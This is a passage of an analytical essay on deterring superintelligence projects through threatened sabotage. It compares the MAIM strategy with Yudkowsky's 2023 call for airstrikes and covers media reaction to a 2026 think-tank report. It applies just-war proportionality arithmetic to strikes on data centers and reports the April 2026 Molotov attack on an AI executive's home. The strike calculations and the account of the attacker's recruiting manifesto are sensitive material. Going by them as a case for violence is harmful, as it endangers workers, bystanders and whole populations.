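Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as three claims that lead to two conclusions. The first is that deterrence through threats of sabotage already exists, and the second is that states should strengthen it. People can accept either conclusion without the other. For example, great powers might already be prepared to sabotage each other's projects, but this situation might be so dangerous that they should try to get out of it.

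### A strike with no premise about extinction

The airstrike in the TIME essay and the last step of MAIM could hit the same building for different reasons.

| | TIME essay (2023) | MAIM (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Feared outcome | Everyone dies, whoever builds the system | A rival dominates, or loses control |
| Treaty | A worldwide ban comes first, and force backs it up | None needed, since each state acts for itself |
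| Airstrikes | The only enforcement step named | The last resort after espionage and cyberattack |
| Tone | An alarmed appeal to the public | A strategy paper in Cold War language |

The case for a strike need not depend on the risk of extinction, as a simple calculation shows. Let p be the chance that a rival's project succeeds and leaves a state at the rival's mercy, and D the resulting loss. Let q be the chance that the project escapes control, and R the resulting loss. A strike stops the project with probability e and starts a war with probability w, and V is the loss from that war. By this calculation, the strike is worth it if e × (pD + qR) is greater than w × V.

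If q is zero, the government fears only domination, not losing control. With p at 60 percent, D at 50 and e at 80 percent, the strike prevents an expected loss of 24 (0.6 × 50 × 0.8). A 10 percent chance of a war with a loss of 100 is an expected loss of 10, so the strike is worthwhile. The government would accept up to a 24 percent chance of war. Somebody like Yudkowsky would put p near zero, because he thinks nobody will control a superintelligence, and q near one. Even if he rated extinction no worse than the war, at 100, he would accept up to about an 80 percent chance of war.

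A government can decide to bomb data centers for ordinary national security reasons, even if it doesn't consider AI ruin the worst possible outcome or believe in it at all. Critics who trace the idea to an obsession with extinction are right about how the TIME essay reached it, but refuting the essay would leave the national security reasons in place. Fear of extinction does, however, make a government willing to take much larger risks.

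An attacker's motive also affects what happens to its own laboratories. Yudkowsky wanted every country to stop large AI training runs, including any that carried out airstrikes. A state that fears only its rival's dominance could destroy the rival's data center and continue training in its own. The rival would then have little reason to give in and good reason to prepare its own strike. MAIM prevents this only if both states are vulnerable to sabotage.

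Hendrycks and his co-authors doubted that a moratorium would hold, because armed forces want many of the dangerous abilities that would trigger it, and states that couldn't check on each other would continue in secret. They thought a treaty would fail without a threat of force behind it, and Yudkowsky agrees. But he wants governments to accept a common rule first, whereas under MAIM fear of sabotage has to restrain states, and a formal agreement may or may not follow.

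The change of tone mattered to some readers. Among the comments on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a reader from the Washington policy world welcomed the discussion of conventional strikes and couldn't understand why AI policy people treated such talk as a gaffe. In Washington, the reader wrote, the gaffe would be to call something a major threat to national security and then rule out military force. Another commenter replied that people had seen others mock Yudkowsky in 2023 and concluded that the subject was too risky to raise. A third thought the essay had lacked what officials would look for, such as steps short of bombing and ways to reach an agreement or track the chips. This was a fair criticism of the essay, though adding milder steps doesn't make bombing any safer.

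### Seeing the project and drawing the line

Mutual assured destruction was easy to understand because an incoming missile is hard to mistake for anything else. The signs of an AI project are much less clear. Mark Beall points out in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and leave radiological traces, whereas AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities around the world already have.

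In May 2025, MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda that treats a "Threat of Sabotage" as one of four broad courses the world could take. They worry that this course would stay stable only while states could both see into each other's AI projects and interfere with them. Neither condition is easy to predict years ahead. A government that lost sight of a rival's work might assume the worst and attack, or might assume there was no danger and let the rival finish.

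Defenders can reply that the largest projects are hard to hide, because the sites are so big and AI companies have had weaker security than a nuclear weapons program. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought that foreign intelligence services would soon notice a secret national project in the desert. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a later reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, argues that a state doesn't need a perfect picture of a rival's project to deter it.

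A satellite could plausibly detect a giant data center, but it can't tell whether the site is running an AI system for millions of customers or training a new one. Spies could find out if they got inside, but they would have more trouble discovering a new training method that a handful of researchers had developed and kept secret.

Even with good intelligence, a government has to decide how much progress is too much. Schelling illustrated the weakness of a vague prohibition with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with both feet in the water and, if that is allowed, stands up and then wades a little deeper. No single step seems worth a quarrel. A state could likewise add chips and let AI systems do a little more of the research each month, without ever taking a step that obviously justifies an attack. Its rival would have to start a war over a small change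 or keep accepting more of them.

A vague threshold for sabotage can help if it makes a cautious government stay well short of it. But a bold government may test where the threshold is, and two governments may disagree about it in good faith. Rivals could avoid some of these problems by publishing numerical limits like those in the MIRI draft, without signing anything. If both sides announced the same limits and let each other check compliance, they would have most of a treaty. MAIM would then differ little from a ban in practice, though it would still lack the conditions that the draft attaches to protective actions.

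### When only missiles are left

MAIM is least dangerous while hackers and insiders can carry out the sabotage. A company that suspects sabotage will screen its staff, isolate its computers and check its results, and these easier methods will stop working. Hendrycks and his co-authors want stronger security around trained systems so that terrorists can't steal them, but much of that security would also keep out a rival's saboteurs. The rival might then have to choose between a missile strike, which would be an open act of war, and letting the project finish. Conventional missiles might not work either if the owners put the chips deep underground.

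Few existing data centers are protected against air attack. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) noted that such sites have defenses against intruders but not against drones or missiles. Early in the 2026 war, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, damaging buildings, starting fires and interrupting the power supply. The Intercept (2026) described this as the first deliberate attack on private-sector data centers in military history.

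This supports the claim that data centers are vulnerable, but it is weak evidence that the threat of attack would deter a great power. The sites provided ordinary cloud services, and neither host country has nuclear weapons. Iran was also already at war with the United States, whereas a peacetime attack on a Chinese or American training site would start a conflict.

Critics also object to the comparison with mutual assured destruction, under which a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike first because of something a rival may build. Such a strike would be preventive, and preventive attacks have poor legal standing and a mixed record. The threat is more believable in one respect, because sabotage may still stop an unfinished project, while retaliating after a nuclear attack gains a state little. The chance of stopping the project also gives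 a nervous government a reason to act early.

The lower steps of escalation, such as cyberattacks, look safer. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. But Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium, so the effects of sabotage can be temporary. To hold back a rival for decades, a state would have to repeat the sabotage many times against people who learned from each attack, and each attempt could lead to escalation.

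In *Against racing to AGI* (July 2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the fear behind these threats. They argue that racing isn't in any country's interest, because it would increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear conflict, and because it is doubtful that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, p in the calculation above should be lower. If p is 20 percent, the strike prevents an expected loss of only 8, less than the 10 lost by striking, so the calculation no longer justifies it.

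They prefer international cooperation, "perhaps" supported by carefully designed deterrence, so they don't reject threats altogether. They agree with the MAIM paper that a bid for dominance would be foolish. But a government acts on its own estimate of p. One that wrongly expected a rival to dominate the world might still launch the strike, and one that wrongly expected to dominate the world itself might make the bid that provokes it.

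Hendrycks and his co-authors reasonably answer many of these objections by arguing that the alternatives are no safer. An open race risks the same attacks without any preparation for them, and an agreement nobody enforces may not last. This supports agreeing on limits and keeping communication channels open before a crisis. It doesn't establish that the threats would work, and if the standoff failed, both states could end up at war and still racing to build AI.

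### The Washington exercise and the word "bomb"

This debate reached a much larger audience through *Superpowers and AGI*, a report published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, was a national security official in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific program. He assumes that AGI either exists or soon will, and asks how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China.

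His conclusions are more cautious than the headlines suggested. He writes that neither country would automatically dominate the other by building AGI, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. He also warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment. Each of these points weakens the case for a preventive strike, which would make little sense if the target wasn't racing or if nobody could tell when the race was nearly over.

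Stokes makes nine recommendations, none of which mentions bombing. They include diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress. He also recommends a scenario exercise, in which officials work through an imagined crisis, to explore "when and how" Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. The players may well decide that an attack would be a disaster. In case China gets AGI first, Stokes wants the government to be ready to copy or steal the technology.

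Stokes went into more detail at an online event on 3 September. According to i-Media's *US Think Tank Lists "Bombing China's AI Data Centers" as an Option* (2026), a Taiwanese account in Chinese, he suggested that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency start working out what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary. The options ranged from diplomacy and cyber operations to physical strikes on data centers, and he accepted that strikes could draw the two countries into all-out war.

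News outlets differed on how much of this was already in Stokes's report. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quoted the report's passages on sabotage by a "laggard state", including the suggestion that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins also highlighted the line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quoted the report as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. In all of these accounts, Stokes wanted the government to examine the option, and none quoted him as recommending an attack.

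The wording grew stronger as the story spread. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) kept the word "consider". OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, had already replaced it with "proposes", above a summary written by an AI system. A week later, the headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, turned it into an instruction. Yudkowsky's proposal for conventional strikes was similarly distorted in 2023 into a call for nuclear ones. However, he had openly asked governments to be willing to strike, whereas Stokes had asked them to find out whether they should be.

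In 2023 much of the argument was about Yudkowsky and the movement around him, and the question of extinction drew laughter in the White House briefing room. In 2026 critics treated Stokes as a member of the foreign policy establishment whose ideas might become policy. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, warned that a strike could start a war between two nuclear powers, and called it extremely reckless to attack data centers because of how somebody might use them in future. Vice had made almost the same objection to the TIME essay. Changing the motive from extinction to rivalry and adopting a more official tone do not answer that objection.

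Chinese commentators were just as hostile. China.com's *"Utterly Reckless": US Think Tank Proposes "Military Strikes" on Chinese Data Centers* accused Stokes of using a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, but conceded that a think tank's report is not a US government decision. Kankan News' *AI Expert: Wild Talk of Attacking Chinese Data Centers Shows the US Is Anxious* (2026), with comments from Peng Jiahao, a researcher in Shanghai, presented the idea as a sign that the US was worried about losing.

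The most detailed reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, writing as a private citizen. In *If the US Military Strikes Chinese Data Centers, Targets on Its Soil Should Be Hit*, Hu (2026) urged China to treat such a strike as a declaration of war and to retaliate against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and against the United States itself, using long-range missiles with conventional warheads. He also called for China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. Hu said he did not want war and that a firm threat was the way to prevent one.

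He also observed that officials in neither country discuss such a confrontation in public. This silence is a difficulty for MAIM, which depends on governments knowing what their rivals will do. A think tank analyst and a retired editor had come closer to exchanging threats than the two governments had, but neither could make commitments on a government's behalf.

Hu's threat of retaliation would also work against the deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors want, in which the fear of sabotage stops states from racing to build superintelligence. If Washington believed him, it would be less likely to bomb a Chinese data center, and Beijing would have less reason to worry that its work there would provoke an attack. American missiles protect American laboratories in the same way. A nuclear power that races may therefore be able to deter a nuclear-armed rival from attacking, at least until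 the rival fears superintelligence more than war.

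## Whether the force would be proportionate

Even if a coalition found a rogue data center, had good evidence about it and could destroy it, the attack could be wrong because of the harm it would do. Just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how states may fight, includes a test of proportionality, under which a measure must not do more harm than it is likely to prevent.

### Proportionality, necessity and last resort

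*Proportionality in the Morality of War* (Hurka, 2005) lists the conditions a war has to meet. The state must have a just cause, usually resistance to an armed attack, and the right intentions. A legitimate authority must declare the war. The war must also have a reasonable hope of success, there must be no less violent way to achieve its aims, and its destruction must not be out of proportion to the good it does. When the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, for example, NATO had a just cause for war, but most people think a military response would have been horribly wrong because it risked a global nuclear war.

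Proportionality is easy to confuse with necessity. In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan explains that proportionality compares an act of defense with doing nothing, whereas necessity compares it with other ways of averting the same harm. If you can stop somebody from pinching you viciously only by killing them, killing is necessary but disproportionate, so you have to put up with the pinch. Similarly, if a coalition could stop a data center only by using disproportionate force, it would have to let the data center run.

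When a state is deciding whether to go to war, necessity means that war must be a last resort. Michael Walzer pointed out that, taken literally, this requirement would rule out every war, since a government can always send another diplomatic note or call another meeting. Hurka therefore treats it as a comparison between war and its alternatives. For each option, a government should estimate the good it might do, its chance of working, and the harm if it fails, such as a bloodier war later.

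The law applies a similar test to single attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". This test is easy to apply to a bridge or an ammunition dump, but it is much less clear that preventing an accident at a computing site counts as a military advantage.

### Staff, neighbors and distant strangers

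In *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, McMahan (2016) distinguishes two kinds of proportionality according to who suffers the harm. People who are morally responsible for a wrongful threat can become liable to harm, meaning they lose their right not to suffer it. Narrow proportionality limits how much a defender may harm them. It can permit more harm than they threaten, such as killing a torturer to stop the torture. Wide proportionality concerns bystanders, who keep all their rights. A defender may harm them only to prevent substantially greater harm to others.

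At a rogue data center, the people most likely to be liable are those who run the forbidden training and know why other governments have banned it. They are less responsible if they sincerely believe their system is safe. McMahan accounts for this with what he calls a combined justification. Someone who is only partly responsible may, for example, be liable to an injury but not to death. Killing them would then inflict harm beyond that injury, and this additional harm would need the same justification as harming a bystander.

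Guards, cleaners and the technicians who repair the cooling system contribute so little that they are closer to bystanders. McMahan thinks it can be wrong to kill even an enemy soldier who is morally innocent and almost certain to contribute nothing significant to an unjust war. The neighbors are plainly bystanders, and so are hospital patients in another city whose records are on the same servers.

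John Alioto, an AI engineer, objected in an April 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira that people work in data centers and that the TIME essay made no exceptions, even for allies. Shapira published the debate as *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026). Warning the workers before an airstrike could save nearly all of them, but it would also give the owners time to remove the chips.

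These deaths, however, make little difference to the calculation. If a raid killed 200 people, all of them bystanders, and each death had to be justified by saving six other people, the strike would have to save 1,200 lives on average. Lowering the chance of extinction by about one in seven million would be enough. Against a country that couldn't retaliate, a strike would therefore be proportionate on almost any serious estimate of the danger. Deaths in a resulting war, above all a nuclear one, could make it disproportionate. McMahan's own example of disproportionate defense is a war that would probably escalate until it killed millions or billions of people in countries that had no part in it.

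### Which benefits and harms count

Hurka argues that all of a war's harms count against it, but that its benefits count in its favor only if they belong to the just cause. The Second World War ended the Depression, but that benefit does not help justify the war, because ending a recession is not a just cause for killing people. If a strike destroyed a data center that would soon have helped researchers find new medicines, that loss would count against the strike, but any lead it gave the attackers' own AI companies would not count in its favor. Hurka sets no time limit on the benefits, so the survival of people a century from now could count if preventing extinction is a just cause.

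Whether the force is proportionate may depend on what the other state has done. Hurka thinks some aims, such as disarming a dangerous country, may count only once there is a sufficient reason for war. If so, Israel's raid on Osirak was wrong however well it turned out. McMahan disagrees in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* and thinks there is a very strong case for the raid. Iraq was still officially at war with Israel, and a state newspaper had written that the reactor was for use against "the Zionist enemy". He also gives weight to the belief that the raid caused no casualties, although eleven people died. His argument doesn't transfer easily to a data center whose owners intend no harm.

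If the target's government retaliated with nuclear weapons, the coalition could say that the government was to blame for those deaths. Hurka points out that this excuse would make every war with a just cause proportionate, including a nuclear war over Czechoslovakia. He considers a compromise in which attackers are less responsible for damage that someone else's wrongdoing makes worse, as when a government fails to repair bombed waterworks. Their responsibility would not be reduced if the wrongdoer started a new process of destruction, as nuclear retaliation would. Hurka doesn't commit to one view, but under this compromise the coalition would have to count the deaths in full.

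*Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War* (McMahan, 2024) argues that even an unjust aggressor can make a just defense disproportionate by credibly threatening something terrible enough. McMahan thinks the risk of Russian nuclear weapons rules out direct NATO intervention in Ukraine. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wants the allies to bomb a dangerous data center even if its owner threatens nuclear retaliation. He could reply that most of the world stays safe if NATO keeps out of Ukraine, while leaving a lethal data center alone endangers everyone, but this reply depends on the strength of the evidence that the data center is lethal.

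### The break-even point

The following calculation uses illustrative figures. Suppose a strike adds a 2 percent chance of a nuclear exchange that kills 4 billion people, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Extinction would kill the 8.2 billion people now alive, so to prevent as many expected deaths as it adds, the strike must lower the chance of extinction by about 0.98 percentage points (80 million divided by 8.2 billion).

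Suppose also that the strike has a 10 percent chance of averting an extinction that would otherwise happen. The result then depends on how likely extinction would be without the strike.

| Chance of extinction without the strike | Reduction from the strike | Expected lives saved | Against 80 million expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 points | 779 million | Passes |
| 10% | 1 point | 82 million | Barely passes |
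| 1% | 0.1 points | 8.2 million | Fails |

On these assumptions, the strike breaks even when the chance of extinction is about 9.8 percent. Changing one assumption at a time changes that figure substantially.

| Assumption changed | Chance of extinction needed to break even |
|---|---|
| The strike has a 50% chance of averting extinction | 2% |
| The strike has a 5% chance of averting extinction | 20% |
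| The chance of a nuclear exchange is 10% | 49% |
| The exchange kills 400 million people | 1% |
| Each expected death requires saving six people | 59% |

A 5 percent chance of success may be realistic, because peacetime strikes on nuclear sites have mostly delayed nuclear programs rather than ended them. Suppose a raid has an even chance of causing a delay, and if it does, researchers or governments have a one-in-ten chance of using that delay to remove the danger for good. The raid would then have a 5 percent chance of averting extinction. Even if extinction followed, the extra years would still be worth something to everyone alive.

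The 2 percent chance of escalation is a guess, and it may be too low for a strike between the leading AI powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. It suggests that they might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Leaders might also miscalculate if they had to decide quickly while handling huge streams of AI-generated data.

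The requirement to save six people for each death comes from McMahan's discussion of the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people onto one where it will kill one. Most people would allow this, but he thinks fewer would if it saved only three or four. Many would want to save more than five if the only way to stop the trolley was to set off a bomb that killed somebody, because the bomb creates a new danger. Most accidental killings of civilians in war are like the bomb, so he infers that justifying each one may require saving six people.

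Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) similarly gives more weight to the harms an act directly causes than to its benefits. Douglas Lackey, whom Hurka's earlier article quotes, is less strict and would permit a war with a just cause unless it does "a great deal more harm than good".

A good reason not to apply the ratio of six here is that AI threatens the same people as the nuclear war, whereas the person on the side track gains nothing from the rescue. McMahan accepts that when the victims and the beneficiaries are the same people, the benefits may only need to equal the harms. In the 10 percent case, the average person would take on a 0.98 percent chance of dying in a nuclear war in exchange for a one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of dying because of AI. But people near likely targets would bear much more than the average risk without having been asked.

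#### Survivors and future people

The calculation so far counts everyone killed in the nuclear war as someone who would otherwise have lived, but somebody who expects doom believes most of them would have died anyway. If the chance of extinction is 95 percent, the expected number of survivors without a strike is only 410 million. Suppose a strike is certain to start the nuclear war and has only a 10 percent chance of averting extinction. The war would leave 4.2 billion people with an 85.5 percent chance of extinction, so the expected number of survivors would rise to about 609 million.

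By this count, the strike would be justified even if it were certain to cause a nuclear war. If the true chance of extinction were 10 percent, the same decision would cut expected survivors from 7.4 billion to 3.8 billion. A government that acted on the higher estimate and was wrong would have caused one of the worst disasters in history.

Counting future people also favors the strike. If they count in full, 80 million deaths matter far less than whether the strike lowers the total risk of ruin. Suppose the strike has a 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war and cuts the risk from AI by only 0.1 percentage points. It is then proportionate unless more than 5 percent of such wars would end in ruin, because 5 percent of 2 percent is 0.1 percent. If it cuts the risk by one point, it is proportionate unless more than half of such wars would end in ruin.

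*Extinction of the human species*, a survey of possible causes, judges that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Somebody who gives future people full weight may therefore consider a strike that risks nuclear war to prevent extinction proportionate, even if it would be grossly disproportionate when only living people count. Just war theory doesn't clearly exclude such reasoning. McMahan thinks a just cause can include preventing outcomes that are worse for no particular person, as when a policy leads to a lower quality of life for future people who would not exist without it.

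### How many people a nuclear war would kill

The figure of 4 billion lies between two estimates. *Extinction of the human species* reports an estimate by Xia and colleagues that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between Russia and the United States more than 5 billion. Most of them would starve, because smoke from burning cities would dim the sun for years and ruin harvests. Responsible Statecraft's *How even a limited nuclear war would destroy the planet* (2022) notes that the 5 billion excludes the millions who would die immediately. The war between India and Pakistan would involve less than 3 percent of the world's nuclear weapons.

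These numbers depend on how much soot rises high enough to stay in the air. Reisner and colleagues expect less soot and a milder effect. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found major uncertainties at every stage of the modeling, including the fires, the climate and the effect on food supplies.

Scientists' views also tend to differ by employer, according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025). Those at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons doubt it. A United Nations panel plans to publish a study in 2027.

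The death toll of a nuclear exchange could decide whether a strike is proportionate. If an exchange killed 400 million people, the strike would break even at a 1 percent chance of extinction. A war with North Korea, which has far fewer weapons than Russia, might also kill far fewer people than the assumed 4 billion.

### What experts think of the danger from AI

In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of something like human extinction, although one version of the question produced a median of 10 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputes such figures and reports critics' complaint that speculation about extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

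A newer survey, from May and June 2026, asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Extinction can't be more likely than this broader catastrophe and is presumably less likely.

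Under the original assumptions, a 5 percent chance of extinction is too low to justify the strike and 10 percent is barely enough. Even this comparison overstates the case for the strike, because the surveys cover the risk from all AI over many decades. A raid on one data center would probably not avert a tenth of a danger spread over so many years and laboratories, unless it also deterred others from building one.

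### How certain one has to be

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should act even if the chance of extinction is only 10 percent, the figure they say many experts give. They call a risk of that size unacceptable and inconsistent with how societies treat other dangers. They write that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They think a 10 percent risk is enough to justify their proposed agreement, which allows force as a last resort.

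This is a strong argument for most of what they propose. Limits on training and inspections of chips cost money and slow down useful work, and a 10 percent chance of extinction easily justifies that. But nuclear regulators demand safeguards from the companies they supervise and close reactors that lack them. They don't risk war by attacking reactors abroad. The comparison therefore shows that governments should do a great deal about a 10 percent risk, but not that they may expose billions of bystanders to another danger.

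Critics answer that the case for risking nuclear war depends on near-certainty of doom. The calculation only partly supports this. A strike with a 50 percent chance of averting extinction would break even if the risk of extinction were 2 percent, so confidence that the strike will work can make up for doubt about the danger. But nobody has good grounds for such confidence about a strike on a nuclear power. If the chances of escalation and of success are both 10 percent, the risk of extinction has to be close to 50 percent for the strike to break even.

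Shapira estimates the chance that the world will be on an irreversible path to destruction by 2050 at around 50 percent, and often gives a range of 10 to 90 percent. He defends airstrikes as a last resort against somebody who breaks a treaty, and objects to judging the whole policy by that one possibility. The arithmetic partly supports him. If a ban has only a one-in-ten chance of ever leading to the strike, the expected deaths fall from 80 million to 8 million, and the ban needs to lower the chance of extinction by only about 0.1 percentage points to offset them. That is a good argument for making the threat if it usually works. But once a government has defied the threat, the coalition must weigh the strike against the full 80 million expected deaths.

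Alioto replied that Shapira could not justify the premise of extinction and that nothing therefore followed from it. When Shapira asked him to suppose the danger was real, Alioto still declined to support the policy and said he was not an expert on military intervention. He was entitled to reject the premise, but he refused to consider the policy as if the premise were true, which left half of Shapira's question unanswered.

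#### Killing on a disputed probability

A strike can be proportionate on the available evidence but disproportionate in fact, or the reverse. A coalition can only act on the evidence. But experts disagree so widely that it could reach almost any conclusion it wanted by choosing whom to believe.

McMahan uses two imaginary cases to test how much evidence preventive killing requires. In the first, you know that an illness will soon temporarily paralyze you, and an enemy has told you that he will kill you then. You have read the detailed plans in his diary, the police don't believe you, and you have nowhere to go. McMahan thinks you may kill him first. In the second, a genetic test shows that a five-year-old who has committed no offense has a more than 99 percent chance of becoming a serial killer. McMahan thinks locking the child up for life may be permissible but would wrong him, and that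 society would owe him compensation. Killing him might be proportionate only if nothing else would work.

Developers who break a ban are somewhere between McMahan's child and his enemy. Unlike the child, they have knowingly begun the dangerous activity, but unlike the enemy, they don't mean to kill anyone. The evidence in both of his cases is also much better than anything now available about superintelligence. McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but rarely is in practice, because the conditions it has to meet are so strict.

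Yudkowsky could reply that the child threatens only a few people, so weaker evidence should be enough when everyone is threatened. That follows if only expected deaths matter. But if the standard of proof falls as the imagined disaster grows, a government can justify an attack by imagining a bigger disaster. It would be safer to demand better evidence for more destructive measures. A 10 percent estimate from many experts could justify export bans and sanctions. Before attacking a nuclear power, a coalition should have evidence that persuades people who didn't already share its fears, such as tests that the target country's own scientists could repeat.

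### Whether anyone has tried milder means

A strike that passes the break-even test can still be unnecessary. Suppose an export ban would lower the chance of extinction by 0.8 percentage points with no risk of war, while the strike would lower it by 1 point. Compared with doing nothing, the strike would save an expected 82 million lives and take an expected 80 million. Compared with the ban, it would save only 16.4 million more while still taking 80 million, so the coalition should choose the ban. McMahan similarly thinks a slightly lower chance of success can be worth accepting if it spares many bystanders.

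Defenders can point out that waiting is also risky, and the MIRI draft lets members skip the milder steps in an emergency. But if safety research succeeded in the meantime, the chance of extinction would fall and the case for the strike would weaken.

Governments have barely tried milder measures. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that were already public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts in the institute's survey, which closed just before that order, gave only a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. By December 2026 there was still no international limit on AI training that a rogue data center could violate. A government could not plausibly claim that bombing another country's data centers was a last resort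 while it kept training its own most powerful systems.

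## Lawful force, private violence and who may decide

A strike can be proportionate and a last resort even if the person who carries it out has no right to do so. If the danger from a data center would justify a president in destroying it, why wouldn't it justify a private citizen? Yudkowsky answers by distinguishing lawful force from violence, a distinction he drew in his replies of March 2023 and worked out at length three years later.

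In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he grants the libertarian point that all law rests on force. Someone who won't pay taxes, won't pay the fine and tries to escape from jail may end up shot. But he describes lawful force as following rules that people can learn, sparing those who obey, and coming from a short list of sources, such as the country, the state and the city. He thinks people ordinarily use the word "violence" only for force that lacks these features. He writes that a bullet makes the same hole whoever fires it, but that most people correctly feel safer near someone who calls for a law than near someone who calls for attacks in the street.

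He doesn't claim that predictable force is always just. His own example is a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest but at least knows how to avoid a beating. The distinction explains why people can live with some kinds of force, but not what gives anyone the right to use it. A protection racket with a fixed monthly price would meet all his conditions, since the shopkeepers know the rule, can avoid harm by paying, and know who would use force if they didn't. Legitimacy requires something more, such as consent, fair procedures or a way to change the rule.

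One reader accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only states can provide it. The reader argued that Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the English Civil War of the 1640s was legitimate because Parliament kept to norms that the king was breaking, not because it was part of the state. The reader added that states often use force capriciously, and that people with no other recourse can be expected to defend themselves.

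The English Civil War shows that legitimacy and state power do not always go together, but it does little to justify a lone attacker. Parliament was elected, at least by the standards of its time. It debated its case in public, and much of the country recognized its authority. Even so, the war killed nearly 200,000 people in England by common estimates and led to military rule under Cromwell. Opponents of AI companies can also use elections and courts in countries that have them, though the process may be slow and they may lose.

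The distinction also causes trouble for Yudkowsky's own proposal. If a coalition published its limits and then bombed a non-signatory's data center, the force would be predictable and the target could have avoided it by not building, but the strike could still be illegal under the UN Charter. Yudkowsky says he wants force with "the shape of law", which describes such a strike better than "lawful" does. The MIRI draft fits even that phrase imperfectly, because Article XII lets any member act on its own reading of the evidence, so any member with the means could attack.

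### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The question of private violence stopped being hypothetical in April 2026. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco property of an AI company's chief executive before dawn on 10 April. The fire damaged a gate and hurt nobody. He then allegedly went to the company's headquarters, where security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. The complaint doesn't name Sam Altman or OpenAI, but Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reported that both confirmed they were the targets.

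The agent describes a document that police found on the suspect, part of which discussed "our impending extinction" by AI. Its author wrote that he had killed or tried to kill the executive, and that if he was going to urge others to commit such crimes, he had to "lead by example". It ended with a letter telling the executive that, if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. On this account, the attack was meant to recruit others as well as to kill the executive.

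Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes incendiary devices. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced the charges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) and said prosecutors would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he had acted to change public policy or coerce officials. State prosecutors charged him with crimes including attempted murder and attempted arson, with penalties from 19 years to life. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. His lawyer said Moreno-Gama had been having a mental health crisis and did not want to harm anyone.

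In June, police were still investigating whether he had help (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). At a hearing on 8 July, the defense said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, treatment in place of prosecution, but his lawyer was not seeking it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

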